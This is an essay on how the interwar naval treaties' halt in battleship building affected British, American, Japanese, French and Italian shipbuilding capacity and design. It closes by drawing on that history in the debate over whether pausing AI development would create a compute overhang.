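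Engineers reduced the vibration by trying different propellers at sea. The *North Carolina* left New York so often for these tests that people called her "the Showboat". The vibration came mostly from a new hull design that engineers could not fully test with models. The cruiser *Atlanta* also suffered from vibration, although the navy had built cruisers throughout the halt. The gap still mattered, because a battleship built in the early 1930s might have exposed the problem before the navy needed the ships for war.

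These faults are weaker evidence of lost experience than the shortages of draughtsmen and older tradesmen. The Americans may also have been lucky with their turrets. If Japan had accepted the 14-inch limit, the ships would have had four-gun turrets, which the United States had never put into service. With the change to 16-inch guns, they instead had three-gun turrets, which American battleships had carried since 1916. In November 1942, off Guadalcanal, the *Washington* used radar to aim her 16-inch guns at night and fatally damaged the Japanese battleship *Kirishima*.

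## Japanese yards, design failures and the Yamato class

Before the treaty, Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on the navy. The sixteen modern capital ships that its parliament approved in 1920 were due by 1927, according to Old Tokyo, a history website. The last four, which were never named, would each have carried eight 18-inch guns. The navy had assigned one to each of the country's four battleship yards: its own arsenals at Kure and Yokosuka, and the private yards of Mitsubishi at Nagasaki and Kawasaki at Kobe.

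Mitsubishi launched the battleship *Tosa* in December 1921, as WW2DB's *Mitsubishi Nagasaki Shipyard* records, and stopped work on it the day before Japan signed the treaty. About 50,000 people watched tugs tow it out of Nagasaki in August 1922, according to The World War II Multimedia Database's *Imperial Japanese Navy Battleship Tosa*. The navy used the hull for weapons tests, then sank it in February 1925.

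### Dismissals and substitute work

The Osaka Mainichi Shimbun article *米国案通り海軍縮小すれば海軍だけで失職十万人* predicted that the American proposals would eliminate 100,000 jobs in the navy alone and put 50,000 warship builders out of work. The first dismissals were much smaller. In October 1922 the navy announced that it would discharge 6,000 skilled workers immediately and 3,000 later, with bonuses and help finding other jobs, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Disarmament in Japan* (1922).

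The Auckland Star's *Japan's Unemployed* (1923) reported 30,000 dismissals from arsenals in Tokyo the following March. The workers demanded two years' pay for each dismissed man and agreed to work slowly. But the report did not distinguish army workers from navy workers, and Tokyo's main arsenal belonged to the army. Shipyards also cut jobs for reasons other than the treaty. According to the Reuters telegram *Japanese Dockyards*, Mitsubishi dismissed 1,100 men at Nagasaki in June 1925 because of a slump in merchant shipping.

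The navy gave its four battleship yards cruisers to build instead. Between 1922 and 1932 they built twelve with guns of about 8 inches: four each at Mitsubishi's Nagasaki yard and Kawasaki's Kobe yard, and two each at the navy's arsenals in Kure and Yokosuka. No private yard in Britain received more than two cruisers in roughly the same period. Kawasaki also built large submarines with help from German designers, and Mitsubishi built the liner *Tatsuta Maru*. The arsenals converted *Akagi* and *Kaga* into carriers, and later did most of the rebuilding of Japan's ten old battleships and battlecruisers, which received new engines, thicker decks and guns that could fire farther.

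Funding became much easier to get after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Spending on new warships rose from 78 million yen in 1933 to 176 million in 1935, and private firms received about 40 per cent of the orders in the navy's three building programmes of the decade. From 1932 the government also subsidised 48 new merchant ships in exchange for the scrapping of older ones. Japanese yards therefore had several years of growing orders before the halt in battleship building ended.

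### More weapons in smaller ships

Japan could not afford as many ships as the United States, so its navy had long tried to make each one stronger than its foreign equivalent. Yuzuru Hiraga, who designed the cancelled 18-inch battleships, applied the same idea to cruisers. His *Yūbari*, completed in 1923, could fire as many guns to one side as cruisers almost twice her size. He saved weight by making the side armour part of the hull's structure instead of attaching it to a hull already strong enough without it.

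Hiraga was also known for refusing requests to add weapons. He left torpedo tubes out of the *Myōkō*-class cruisers because he thought exploding torpedoes could wreck the ship. After he went abroad in 1923, his successor, Kikuo Fujimoto, who was more willing to meet the naval staff's demands, added the tubes. Fujimoto designed the large "Special Type" destroyers of the late 1920s, then cruisers, destroyers and torpedo boats with even heavier weapons for their size.

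Saving weight in this way could make a ship less stable. Engines and hull structure are mostly low in a ship, but guns and torpedo tubes have to go on deck. If designers lighten the engines and hull to fit more guns, the ship can stay within its weight limit while its centre of gravity rises.

### The *Tomozuru*

The London treaty of 1930 limited Japan's total destroyer tonnage but exempted ships of up to 600 tons. According to Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, Japan therefore dropped its planned 1,000-ton destroyer and ordered torpedo boats of under 600 tons instead. Each was to have three 5-inch guns, four torpedo tubes and a speed of 30 knots. Navypedia calculates that weapons made up 22.7 per cent of the boats' displacement.

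The navy had clear warnings about these boats. The first, the *Chidori*, was launched in April 1933, and builders then found that she was 30 tons too heavy and that her centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher than planned. On trials that autumn she rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the test. The builders added bulges to her sides, after which she rolled only 20 degrees in a sharper turn. The navy accepted her and gave her sister ship, the *Tomozuru*, the same bulges.

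The *Tomozuru* entered service on 24 February 1934. On 12 March she capsized while returning to Sasebo from a night exercise, with a strong wind and high waves behind her. Ships found her floating upside down that afternoon and towed her into port with some of the crew still alive inside, but 100 men died.

A ship rolls back upright because its buoyancy shifts towards the lower side as it leans. The righting lever is the horizontal distance between the upward push of the water and the downward pull of the ship's weight. A higher centre of gravity shortens this lever. The *Tomozuru*'s righting lever was never longer than about 28 centimetres, and it fell to zero when the ship leaned about 64 degrees. The navy later required its ships to score at least 1.0 on a stability index. The *Tomozuru* would have scored 0.483, according to *A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru*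 (Kojima, 2021).

An inquiry under Admiral Kichisaburō Nomura took three weeks to conclude that poor stability had caused the accident. Kojima, a ship designer, thinks this explanation is incomplete. He reconstructed the hull from surviving drawings and compared the energy the boat could absorb before capsizing with the energy the wind and waves would have supplied. The units here are degrees of roll multiplied by metres of righting lever:

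| Direction of the wind | Energy the boat could absorb | Energy from wind and waves |
|---|---|---|
| Behind and to one side, as she was steering | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Directly from the side | 8.1 | 8.6 |

On these figures, she should have survived on her original course. Kojima argues that a wave from behind swung her round until she lay side-on to the sea, an accident called broaching. Salvagers found her rudder turned 32.5 degrees, which suggests her crew had been trying to stop a turn. The second result is close enough that slightly different assumptions about the weather could reverse it. But even if the steering started the accident, a more stable boat would have had a better chance of surviving it.

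The navy drew up modifications for each of its ships, carried them out in 1934 and 1935, and reconsidered every design under construction. It suspended Fujimoto, who died in January 1935. Rear Admiral Keiji Fukuda took over, and Hiraga, by then a professor in Tokyo, returned as an adviser.

### The Fourth Fleet

The next failure was in hull strength. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet, assembled for that year's exercises, ran into a typhoon about 250 miles off north-eastern Japan. The bows of two Special Type destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and the *Yūgiri*, broke off. The storm damaged every ship caught in it to some degree, including two aircraft carriers and the new cruiser *Mogami*.

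A ship in large waves bends like a beam. When its ends are on two crests and its middle is over the trough, the bending squeezes the deck. Designers in many countries checked a ship's strength against an imaginary wave as long as the ship and one-twentieth as high. The typhoon's waves were about one-tenth as high as they were long. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, reports that these steeper waves increased the calculated stress on the destroyers by 45 per cent in the middle and 69 per cent near the bow. To save weight, the designers had made the structure thinner towards the ends. The deck plates there buckled, and repeated bending turned the wrinkles into cracks.

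The navy had received a warning about this too. In July 1935 the destroyer *Murakumo* developed similar wrinkles in rough water near Tokyo Bay. An officer at Yokosuka blamed a serious lack of strength and advised the navy to reconsider sending the class to the exercises. His superior feared a scandal just before the exercises began, so he refused and had only the *Murakumo* reinforced.

This time the investigation lasted until April 1936. Workers stripped most of the plates and decks from many of the smaller ships, lifted off their bridges and propped them up on logs while they strengthened the hulls. They finished most of the reinforcement by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938, so the work took up dock space and skilled labour while the navy was preparing to build battleships.

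The navy also became more cautious about welding, which Fujimoto's designs used to avoid the weight of rivets and overlapping plates. Investigators did not think welding had caused the bows to break, but they found that many welded hulls were weaker than expected. The *Mogami*'s welded bow had been wrinkled since construction, and the wrinkles grew in the storm. Builders returned to rivets for the joints most important to a ship's strength. Kobayashi thinks they had relied too much on a method they did not yet understand.

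### Mistakes that practice did not prevent

Japan's design failures came in the types it built most often during the halt in battleship building, so lost practice cannot have caused them. The designers tried to save more weight in each new class before they had learned how the previous one behaved in bad weather. The Special Type served for about seven years before a storm exposed its weakness.

Kobayashi blames the treaties for making Japan put too many guns into ships that were too light. This is convincing for the *Tomozuru*, whose size came directly from the 600-ton exemption, but less so for the Special Type. The Washington treaty did not limit destroyers, and the first ships of the class entered service before the London treaty took effect. The Washington treaty influenced the class at most indirectly, since the navy wanted powerful destroyers to make up for having fewer battleships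 than the United States.

Britain and the United States designed ships under the same treaties without a similar series of accidents before the war, although three American destroyers with nearly empty fuel tanks sank in a typhoon in December 1944. The weight limits made Japan's mistakes more likely, but its navy chose how many weapons to carry and twice underestimated warnings from its own staff. Regular building at least exposed the faults in peacetime. By the time the navy approved the *Yamato*'s design in March 1937, it had changed its rules on stability and strength, and Fukuda and Hiraga, who were in charge of the repairs, were also working on the battleship.

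### Preparing for the *Yamato*

Japan began designing its next battleship in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Naval leaders knew that the United States could build far more ships, so they wanted each of theirs to fight several opponents at once. Designers produced 24 preliminary designs over two years, with guns ranging from 16 to 18.1 inches (46 centimetres). Most of these combined steam turbines with diesel engines, which burn less fuel.

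Japanese designers abandoned the diesels late in the process because similar engines in the submarine depot ship *Taigei* had a basic design fault and needed constant repair. Replacing a failed engine in the *Yamato* would have meant cutting through an armoured deck 8 inches thick. Because Japan had kept building other large ships, its designers found the fault in a depot ship rather than in a battleship. British designers had no similar trial for their four-gun turret.

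Tests on the *Tosa*'s hull also influenced the *Yamato*'s design. A shell that fell short travelled underwater and hit the hull below its side armour. Japan then developed a shell designed to do this, and gave the *Yamato* a lower strip of armour to protect against such hits.

The old battlecruiser *Hiei*, which Japan had kept as a training ship under the London treaty, was another test ship. Kure began rebuilding her as a full warship in late 1936 and used her to try out the tower-shaped bridge and fire control equipment planned for the *Yamato*. The work lasted until January 1940, seven months before the *Yamato*'s launch, so it came too late to influence the new ship's hull or turrets.

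Kure had to expand its steel and gun works to make those turrets and their armour, and it bought a giant lathe from Germany for the guns. It made side armour up to 16 inches thick and turret faces 26 inches thick. It hardened these plates with heat alone, which avoided the long process of soaking carbon into the steel. For the deck, its metallurgists developed an alloy with nickel, chromium and molybdenum. In the navy's own tests, this performed 10 to 15 per cent better than the older type of plate. Each gun weighed about 145 tons, and each three-gun mounting about 2,700 tons, compared with 1,550 for the four-gun mounting of the *King George V*.

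Kure deepened its building dock and put a roof over part of it to hide the *Yamato*. Mitsubishi strengthened a slipway at Nagasaki for the *Musashi* and hung a huge rope screen around it. The navy officially described the ships' guns as 40-centimetre weapons. The secrecy worked so well that American intelligence still listed the ships with 16-inch guns in July 1945, after both had sunk.

| Ship | Builder | Laid down | Launched | Result |
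|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yamato* | Kure | November 1937 | August 1940 | In service December 1941 |
| *Musashi* | Mitsubishi, Nagasaki | March 1938 | November 1940 | In service August 1942 |
| *Shinano* | Yokosuka | May 1940 | October 1944 | Finished as a carrier, November 1944 |
| Number 111 | Kure | November 1940 | – | Cancelled in March 1942, about 30 per cent complete |

### A jump, or a delayed plan?

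The *Yamato* was far larger than any battleship Japan had built before the halt, which might suggest an overhang. The better comparison is with the four ships that Japan had planned to finish by 1927:

| Feature | Cancelled ships of 1922 | *Yamato* |
|---|---|---|
| Main guns | Eight 18-inch | Nine 18.1-inch |
| Thickest side armour | 13 inches | 16 inches |
| Engine power | 150,000 horsepower | 150,000 horsepower |
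| Boilers | 22 | 12 |
| Speed | 30 knots | 27 knots |
| Displacement | 46,700 tons (normal load) | 64,000 tons (standard) |

Japanese designers had already drawn up battleships with guns the size of the *Yamato*'s before the treaty. Boilers had clearly improved since then, as twelve could now produce the power that had once required 22. But much of the *Yamato*'s extra protection came from making the ship bigger, which Japan could do because it had left the treaties. The cancelled ships never got beyond drawings, so they might have come out heavier or slower than planned, and Japan might not have been able to pay for them. Even so, the building holiday seems to have delayed Japan's very large battleships more than it caused them.

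The *Yamato*'s worst known weakness was the underwater joint between her thick upper side armour and the thinner strip beneath it. A torpedo explosion could break this joint open. In December 1943 a single torpedo from the American submarine *Skate* caused serious damage there. The spaces behind the armour were only about 17 feet deep and had no liquid in them to absorb the blast. The same kind of joint may have contributed to the loss of the *Shinano*, which four torpedoes sank ten days after she entered service. She was also unfinished, and her crew controlled the flooding badly.

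The strip of armour the navy added because of the *Tosa* tests helped against shells but created a weak point against torpedoes. The treaty's weight limit did not cause the mistake, because it did not apply to the *Yamato*. An earlier class with the same arrangement might have exposed the fault in time. The ships' light anti-aircraft guns were also poor, but the whole Japanese fleet used them, so the gap in battleship building did not cause this weakness.

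### State arsenals and private firms

Kure made armour, guns, mountings and complete ships on one site. Because the state paid for all of it, the yard did not need to earn a profit between battleships, and no merger or bankruptcy could close its gun shops. In Britain, private companies owned the heavy armour and mounting works, and companies that could not find enough other business left the trade. State ownership probably helped Japan keep plant that had no civilian customers.

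But Japan's support was not continuous, as the thousands of dismissals in 1922 show. Its navy also spent more as the restart approached, and the navy's share of government spending rose from 15.4 per cent in 1931 to 25.5 per cent in 1936. With a similar increase in orders, British yards might have kept more of their capacity, whoever owned them. Japan also bought expertise abroad, including shell technology from Hadfields in Sheffield.

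Gun mountings remained a bottleneck in Japan despite its state arsenals. Kure made them for both the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, and the navy had to build a special transport, the *Kashino*, to carry the *Musashi*'s guns and turrets to Nagasaki. Japan completed two battleships after the halt, while Britain completed the five *King George V*s. Japan's ships were much larger, but it never had to supply turrets for five at once.

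The quality of the two countries' mountings is even harder to compare. The *Prince of Wales* fought four months after she entered service, and many people recorded the failures of her guns. The *Yamato* had more than five months of training before her admiral declared her ready, and she fired her main guns at enemy ships in only one battle, in October 1944. Just before the occupation in 1945, Japanese officers destroyed nearly all the drawings and records of the class, including most of the evidence of any trouble Kure had with the turrets.

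## What the cases share and how much of the loss the treaty caused

Britain, the United States and Japan all began building battleships again in 1937, and all three had similar problems. They could still build large hulls and powerful engines, because cruisers, liners and carriers had kept those trades busy. They had more difficulty with the parts that only battleships needed, especially turrets in Britain and Japan and the thickest armour in the United States. Britain and the United States also ran short of draughtsmen. These similarities do not prove that the treaty was to blame, since budget cuts and the trade slump also left specialists without work.

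### Build times before and after the gap

Build times are a simple but rough test of lost capacity. The table lists the last battleship each of the five treaty powers began before its long gap and later finished, and the first one it began afterwards.

| Country | Last before the gap (laid down) | Months from keel to commissioning | First after the gap (laid down) | Months from keel to commissioning | Years between keels |
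|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | *Nelson* (December 1922) | 56 | *King George V* (January 1937) | 45 | 14 |
| United States | *West Virginia* (April 1920) | 44 | *North Carolina* (October 1937) | 41 | 17½ |
| Japan | *Mutsu* (June 1918) | 41 | *Yamato* (November 1937) | 49 | 19½ |
| France | *Lorraine* (November 1912) | 40 | *Dunkerque* (December 1932) | 52 | 20 |
| Italy | *Andrea Doria* (March 1912) | 48 | *Littorio* (October 1934) | 66 | 22½ |

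These gaps leave out hulls that never became battleships. With those hulls included, the gap was about 16 years for the United States and Japan and about 19 for France and Italy.

British and American yards built faster after the holiday, while those in the other three countries took longer. None of the ten ships was ready within the three years that the treaty's tables allowed for construction. The five older ships also missed that target, so missing it in 1940 is poor evidence that the yards had lost skill.

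The ships had also become larger. The *Yamato* weighed about twice as much as the *Mutsu* but took only a fifth longer to build, and the *North Carolina* was heavier than the *West Virginia* but took slightly less time.

Comparing the *King George V* with the *Nelson* makes Britain's restart look better than it was, because nobody was in a hurry to finish the *Nelson*, which took 56 months. The *Warspite*, laid down in 1912 during Britain's race with Germany, took only about 28 months. The *King George V* was very slow by that standard, although she was heavier than the *Warspite* and had more complicated turrets. The *Hood* took about 43 months because the navy redesigned her after Jutland and needed escort ships more urgently. Britain's build time before the gap therefore depends on which ship one chooses.

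War also distorted the later figures. The five ships of the *King George V* class shared a design, but their build times ranged from 45 to 62 months. That spread is larger than the change in any country's figures except Italy's. Some of the difference arose because wartime decisions gave certain ships priority for workers and materials. Such decisions cannot explain the *Littorio*'s build time, because Italy entered the war a month after commissioning her.

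Build times also exclude problems before keel-laying or after commissioning, such as the years that drawing offices spent on turrets. By this measure, the *Prince of Wales* was finished while workmen were still repairing her guns. Build times show that every country could still build a battleship, but not how many it could build at once or how well the ships worked.

### How far did British industry decline?

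Historians disagree about how much capacity Britain lost. In the 1970s Correlli Barnett and Paul Kennedy treated the navy's weakness as part of a longer decline in British industrial power. But Miller points out that Kennedy's history of British naval power, which is more than 400 pages long, has only one paragraph on the interwar arms industry. Miller and G. A. H. Gordon, who studied how the navy bought its ships, make a more detailed case that disarmament did serious harm. They disagree about who planned the recovery. Gordon concentrates on the Admiralty, while Miller gives more weight to industrialists and the committees they advised.

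Their best evidence is that merchant work was a poor substitute for naval work. Gordon found that the labour for an 8,000-ton cruiser cost about twenty times as much as for a cargo ship of the same size. In 1935 the cruiser *Southampton*, from John Brown's yard, cost just over £2 million, about half of it for guns, armour and other equipment made elsewhere. The following year the same yard built a cargo ship of similar size for £83,500. Between the wars, naval ships were a sixth of the tonnage the yard launched but brought in half of its profits. A yard could therefore be busy with merchant ships and still lose the naval work that paid for its specialists.

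In *The British military-industrial complex in history*, Edgerton (2008) argues that a sizeable British arms industry survived disarmament. He estimates that it employed at least 84,000 people before rearmament, including workers in state factories and about 20,000 at Vickers. Britain spent about 3 per cent of its national income on defence in 1928, compared with 3.5 per cent in 1913 and 2 per cent in the late nineteenth century.

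Britain also sold many weapons abroad. In the mid-1930s Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, played down this trade to a royal commission on private arms manufacture. He said Britain had only 11.1 per cent of the world market in 1934, excluding sales within the empire. But Edgerton writes that by the same measure Britain was the world's largest exporter in 1929, 1930 and 1931, with between 19 and 28.1 per cent of the market.

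These export shares are a poor guide to battleships because they exclude warships and military aircraft. When Edgerton includes them, British arms exports come to about £6 million a year, less than the £7.5 million cost of one *King George V*. A country could also export many rifles, shells and aircraft and still have nobody designing heavy turrets.

Historians disagree about warship tonnage mainly because they count different years. In *Warfare State*, Edgerton argues that 1913 is an unfair starting point because Britain was then in a naval race with Germany. He says Britain launched a million tons of naval ships between 1928 and 1941, more than any other country. Miller still finds a steep fall when he starts from the decade before that race, from 82,000 tons a year to below 28,000 or below 20,000, depending on the years he counts.

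Edgerton's million tons averages about 77,000 tons a year, almost as much as before the naval race with Germany, but it includes rearmament and the first years of the war. His figure is useful for judging how well Britain recovered, and Miller's for judging how little work the yards had before the recovery began.

Packard blames official attitudes more than disarmament or budget cuts for the poor relations between the government and arms firms. During the First World War, ordinary factories had learned to make weapons in huge numbers, so planners came to think that specialist firms mattered less. Lloyd George's refusal to preserve the Coventry works in 1919 fits this explanation. The planners' view was reasonable for army shells but not for battleship turrets, which ordinary factories had never made.

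Miller objects that Packard uses Vickers to represent the whole industry. Even in its worst year after the war, Vickers made a profit of more than £400,000, and it paid shareholders at least 4 per cent in all but three years between the wars. Beardmore and Palmers did far worse. But Vickers soon became the only turret maker, so its financial health mattered more than Miller's objection suggests. Vickers was profitable enough to survive, but that did not mean it had enough turret plant.

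Other historians judge the navy against its rivals. Maiolo's *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?* (2014) calls British naval decline a "persistent myth" and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hold back other naval powers. On this view, the treaty helped Britain by stopping larger American and Japanese programmes. John Ferris, as summarised by Miller, argues that Britain still had the world's largest and most modern fleet in the 1920s and lost its supremacy in the 1930s. By 1935 its fleet was among the oldest. Ferris also thinks Britain's shipbuilding capacity was bound to exceed what the threats of the 1920s could justify, which makes some closures look sensible.

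Miller answers that Britain did not have to keep the whole industry, and that limited investment, including stockpiles and training, could have eased the shortages of guns, armour and skilled workers. Edgerton's work partly supports this view, because he identifies the makers of armour, guns and mountings, rather than the shipyards, as the most important sites in warship building. The two sides' evidence is easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because Britain kept a large arms industry but had very little spare capacity in the few works essential to building battleships.

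### Losses with other causes

Much of the damage began before the treaty. Sheffield's armour orders had collapsed by 1920, and *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* emphasises the outcome of the First World War and its aftermath. Miller gives the navy's spending for financial years beginning in April:

| Financial year | Naval spending |
|---|---|
| 1919–20 | £156.5 million |
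| 1920–21 | £88.4 million |
| 1921–22 | £80.8 million |
| 1922–23 | £56.2 million |
| 1923–24 | £52.6 million |
| 1925–26 | £59.7 million |
| 1930–31 | £52.6 million |

Almost three-quarters of the fall in British naval spending between 1919–20 and 1923–24 came before 1922–23, the first full financial year under the treaty. Much of that earlier fall was due to the end of wartime spending. Spending fell by another £24.6 million in 1922–23, when both the treaty and the Geddes committee's cuts were taking effect.

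The four cancelled battlecruisers account for only part of that cut. At roughly £7 million each, the price of the *Nelson*, they would have cost £28 million, or £7 million a year over four years. They were larger than the *Nelson* and would probably have cost more, but even £10 million a year would have been less than half the cut. The treaty also saved money by retiring old battleships and their crews. But Britain had strong reasons to cut spending anyway, since interest on its war debts took about 40 per cent of government spending during the 1920s.

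The shipyards' largest problem was too many slipways. Britain had about 200 more than in 1913 and almost thirty new shipbuilding firms, while countries such as Sweden, Japan and the Netherlands had expanded their own yards. By 1923 Britain's share of world shipbuilding was two-thirds of what it had been before the war. The orders for four battlecruisers mattered greatly to the firms that lost them, but the ships would have occupied only four slipways and could not have rescued the whole industry.

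The Treasury also cut work that the treaty allowed. Churchill opposed a cruiser programme that aimed at a fleet of at least seventy, which the Treasury calculated would add £25 million a year by 1928 to a naval budget of about £55 million. A government committee recommended limiting the budget to £58 million, and the Cabinet accepted seven cruisers, six fewer than the Admiralty had requested. The Washington treaty set no limit on cruiser numbers, so it did not directly cause this loss.

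However, the treaty made it easier for the Treasury to refuse money. In March 1920 the government had promised Parliament that the British navy would be at least as strong as any other. While the United States was building battleships, the Admiralty could use each new American ship as an argument for a British one. Once both countries had accepted the same fixed limit, this argument lost most of its force. Miller therefore describes the treaty as shifting power from the Admiralty to the Treasury. In *Conclusion and Retrospective*, the last chapter of his later book, he calls the small subsidies and work-sharing schemes of the 1920s signs of how little influence the Admiralty and the arms firms had.

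Poor planning was another cause. The Principal Supply Officers' Committee began work in 1924 but did not produce its first rough estimate of the materials Britain would need in a war until March 1929. Even then it covered only the largest shipyards. The government began serious planning after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and by 1935 officials had detailed records of firms and their suppliers. The treaty would not have stopped them from collecting this information ten years earlier, when it might have helped them protect the works that were hardest to replace.

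### France and Italy as a test

France and Italy offer a partial test of what navies would have built without the ban. Both could have begun new battleships in 1927, but France waited until December 1932 and Italy until October 1934.

Meanwhile, France and Italy each laid down seven cruisers with 8-inch guns between 1924 and 1931. These were much cheaper than battleships and more useful for scouting and protecting trade. France began the *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons, after Germany had started building small armoured ships with 11-inch guns. Italy responded with two much larger ships. Each navy resumed building battleships in response to a rival, several years after the treaty had allowed it.

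The French and Italian cases are strong evidence that being allowed to build battleships was not enough to make governments order them. They also weaken the claim that Britain would have built battleships steadily without the treaty. Britain and the United States built fewer cruisers in the 1920s than they were allowed to, for similar reasons. Their governments were short of money and did not expect a war soon.

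But the treaty also influenced France and Italy, which had less need for new battleships because the larger navies had stopped building them. Both had smaller navies and less money than Britain, and neither had a new class of battleships on order in 1921. Britain had already ordered four ships when the conference opened, so the treaty cancelled existing contracts.

The slow restarts in France and Italy suggest that a building gap caused by money and policy can be as harmful as one required by treaty. The *Dunkerque* took a year longer to build than the *Lorraine*, and the *Littorio* took 66 months. Lost practice is only one possible explanation, because both new ships were larger and faster than their predecessors and peacetime budgets may have slowed the work. If lost practice contributed, the treaty caused only part of that loss, since France and Italy had finished no battleships begun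 after 1912 and chose not to start any for several years after 1927.

### What Britain might have built without a treaty

Without the treaty, Britain would probably have finished the four battlecruisers it had ordered in 1921. The Cabinet had approved them, and the firms had begun to prepare their plant. The *Nelson* and the *Rodney* replaced some of this work, but they totalled no more than 70,000 tons, compared with about 192,000 for the four battlecruisers. Armour and turret makers would have had more work until about 1926, and Cammell might have modernised its armour shops as planned.

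It is harder to say what would have come next. The Admiralty also had a design for battleships with 18-inch guns but had not ordered any. Most of Britain's best battleships had entered service between 1915 and 1917, and Miller thinks the navy was unlikely to replace them before the 1930s, with or without a treaty. In 1925 the Cabinet was reluctant to pay even for cruisers that cost about a fifth as much as the *Hood*. Without the treaty, shipyards would most likely have had a larger burst of work in the early 1920s, then several years with few or no new battleships to build.

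Without the treaty, the American and Japanese programmes might have forced Britain to keep building. If the United States had finished every ship it had begun, the Admiralty could have used the government's promise of March 1920 to demand more ships. British industry would have kept more capacity, but at a price the country could hardly afford. The race might also have stopped soon for lack of money. The American Congress was slow to fund even cruisers in the mid-1920s, and Japan, already spending heavily on its navy, faced a huge rebuilding bill after the 1923 earthquake.

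The treaty's direct effect was therefore larger in the United States and Japan, where it stopped work on many hulls already under construction. Its effect on Britain was smaller in tonnage but harder to reverse, because private firms there were less able to keep idle plant. The British armour trade had just begun to recover when the treaty caused it to collapse again. The treaty did not cause most of the shipyard unemployment or the closure of the Coventry works. Its clearest effect was on heavy turrets, because it removed almost the only ships that used them and no firm could expect new orders until a set date.

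### Did the extension of 1930 do more harm?

During the first ten years, firms had a reason to wait, because the original treaty allowed the first two replacement ships to be laid down in 1931. The Admiralty would have ordered their turrets before then. The drawing offices had designed the *Nelson*'s turrets around 1922, so they would have gone seven or eight years without designing a new battleship mounting. The extension lengthened this gap to about thirteen years, long enough for many experienced men to retire. It also meant that firms had kept plant ready for orders that never came.

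Britain gave up ten planned replacement ships when the London treaty extended the holiday. It had given up only four battlecruisers in the original halt, and the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* partly made up for those. The treaty also limited the total tonnage of cruisers and destroyers, which had been the best substitutes for battleship work. The Depression was destroying the market for liners and cargo ships at the same time, so the yards had fewer ways to keep their workers than in the 1920s.

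However, Britain probably would not have built all ten ships on time. Two were due in 1931, when a financial crisis brought down the government, and two more in 1932. The French and Italian delays also suggest that governments would have postponed expensive orders whatever the treaty allowed.

Even a delayed programme could have made a difference. The original schedule included five ships for each country between 1934 and 1936, when money was becoming easier to find. If Britain had begun only two of them in 1934, Vickers-Armstrongs would have had to design and build new turrets about three years before it began work on the *King George V* turrets. The company would have had a reason to train draughtsmen and fitters earlier, and the navy could have found some of the turret faults before the war.

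Most of the British mergers and closures had other causes or came too early for the extension to have caused them. The first ten years therefore did more to reduce the number of firms. The extension probably did more to delay the restart, because it took away orders that could have put the surviving specialists back to work before rearmament. This assumes Britain would have ordered at least a few of the ships it gave up, which is likely only after about 1933. If so, the last three years of the holiday did the most damage, when the Admiralty knew it needed new battleships but could not lay them down.

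## The naval holiday in the debate over pausing AI

The debate over pausing AI development is much more about overhang than about erosion. Opponents fear that chips would improve and accumulate during a pause, and that companies would make a sudden leap when it ended. At least one opponent has cited American warship building after the treaty as a precedent.

AI companies train a model, the software behind a product such as a chatbot, on huge amounts of data. Specialised chips process the data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The amount of calculation that a set of chips can do is called "compute". Companies also need compute to run finished models for customers, so data centres might keep buying chips even if governments banned the training of more powerful models.

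### How unused compute could build up

If training stops for two years while the available compute grows 2.5-fold a year, companies will have 6.25 times as much compute when training resumes (2.5 × 2.5). If data centres also stop installing chips, companies will resume with only the compute they had when they stopped.

Recent growth has been slightly faster than that. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, a rate that would multiply it by nine in two years. But the stock may not keep tripling, because Epoch AI also estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. In 2025 the industry added twice as much compute as it had at the start of the year. If additions kept growing 2.5 times a year from there, the stock would be about 6.8 times as large after two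 years.

The table below uses the tripling rate and assumes that companies always use the same share of the world's compute for their largest training runs. It sets the compute used for those runs at 1 when the pause begins.

| Time | No pause | Only training stops | Training and chip installation stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After two years, just before the restart | 9 | 1 | 1 |
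| After three years | 27 | 27 | 3 |

If a two-year pause stops only training, the compute used for training jumps 27-fold in the third year, compared with a threefold rise without a pause, but both paths end that year at the same level. The companies that paused would probably still be behind where they would otherwise have been, because they would have missed two years of lessons from training and using larger models. A pause can therefore cause a much bigger jump without producing more capable AI than steady development would.

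### What happens after the restart

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, gives a similar result. In the model, a laboratory stops at one level of ability while compute keeps growing. When it resumes, it passes later milestones faster than it would have without stopping. It still finishes late, but the delay is shorter than the pause.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how risk changes with speed. The paper separates the risk of having a powerful model in existence, which builds up every month, from the risk of moving to a more powerful one. It assumes that the second risk is proportional to speed, so a laboratory that moves twice as fast runs twice that risk each month for half as many months, and the total for that risk is the same. Moving faster also leaves less time for the first risk to build up at each later level. In the paper's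 example, a pause that starts at month 12.8 makes no difference to total risk, and a later one increases it.

But risk might rise more steeply than speed, because people would have less time to notice and correct problems. If it rose with the square of speed, doubling the speed would quadruple the monthly risk and double the total risk. The paper identifies this as the overhang worry. It cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which warns of very fast progress if an international agreement ended and released unused compute. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who lists compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

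Better algorithms could add to the jump. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It would halve three times in two years, so companies could do the same work with an eighth of the compute. Combined with nine times as many chips, this would be equivalent to a 72-fold increase in compute. Stopping chip installation would prevent the ninefold increase in chips but not necessarily the gains from better algorithms.

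The 72-fold figure is probably too high for a real pause, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence. It measures AI capability by the length of software tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. In the model, halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of this measure. In one illustrative scenario, slower compute growth delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

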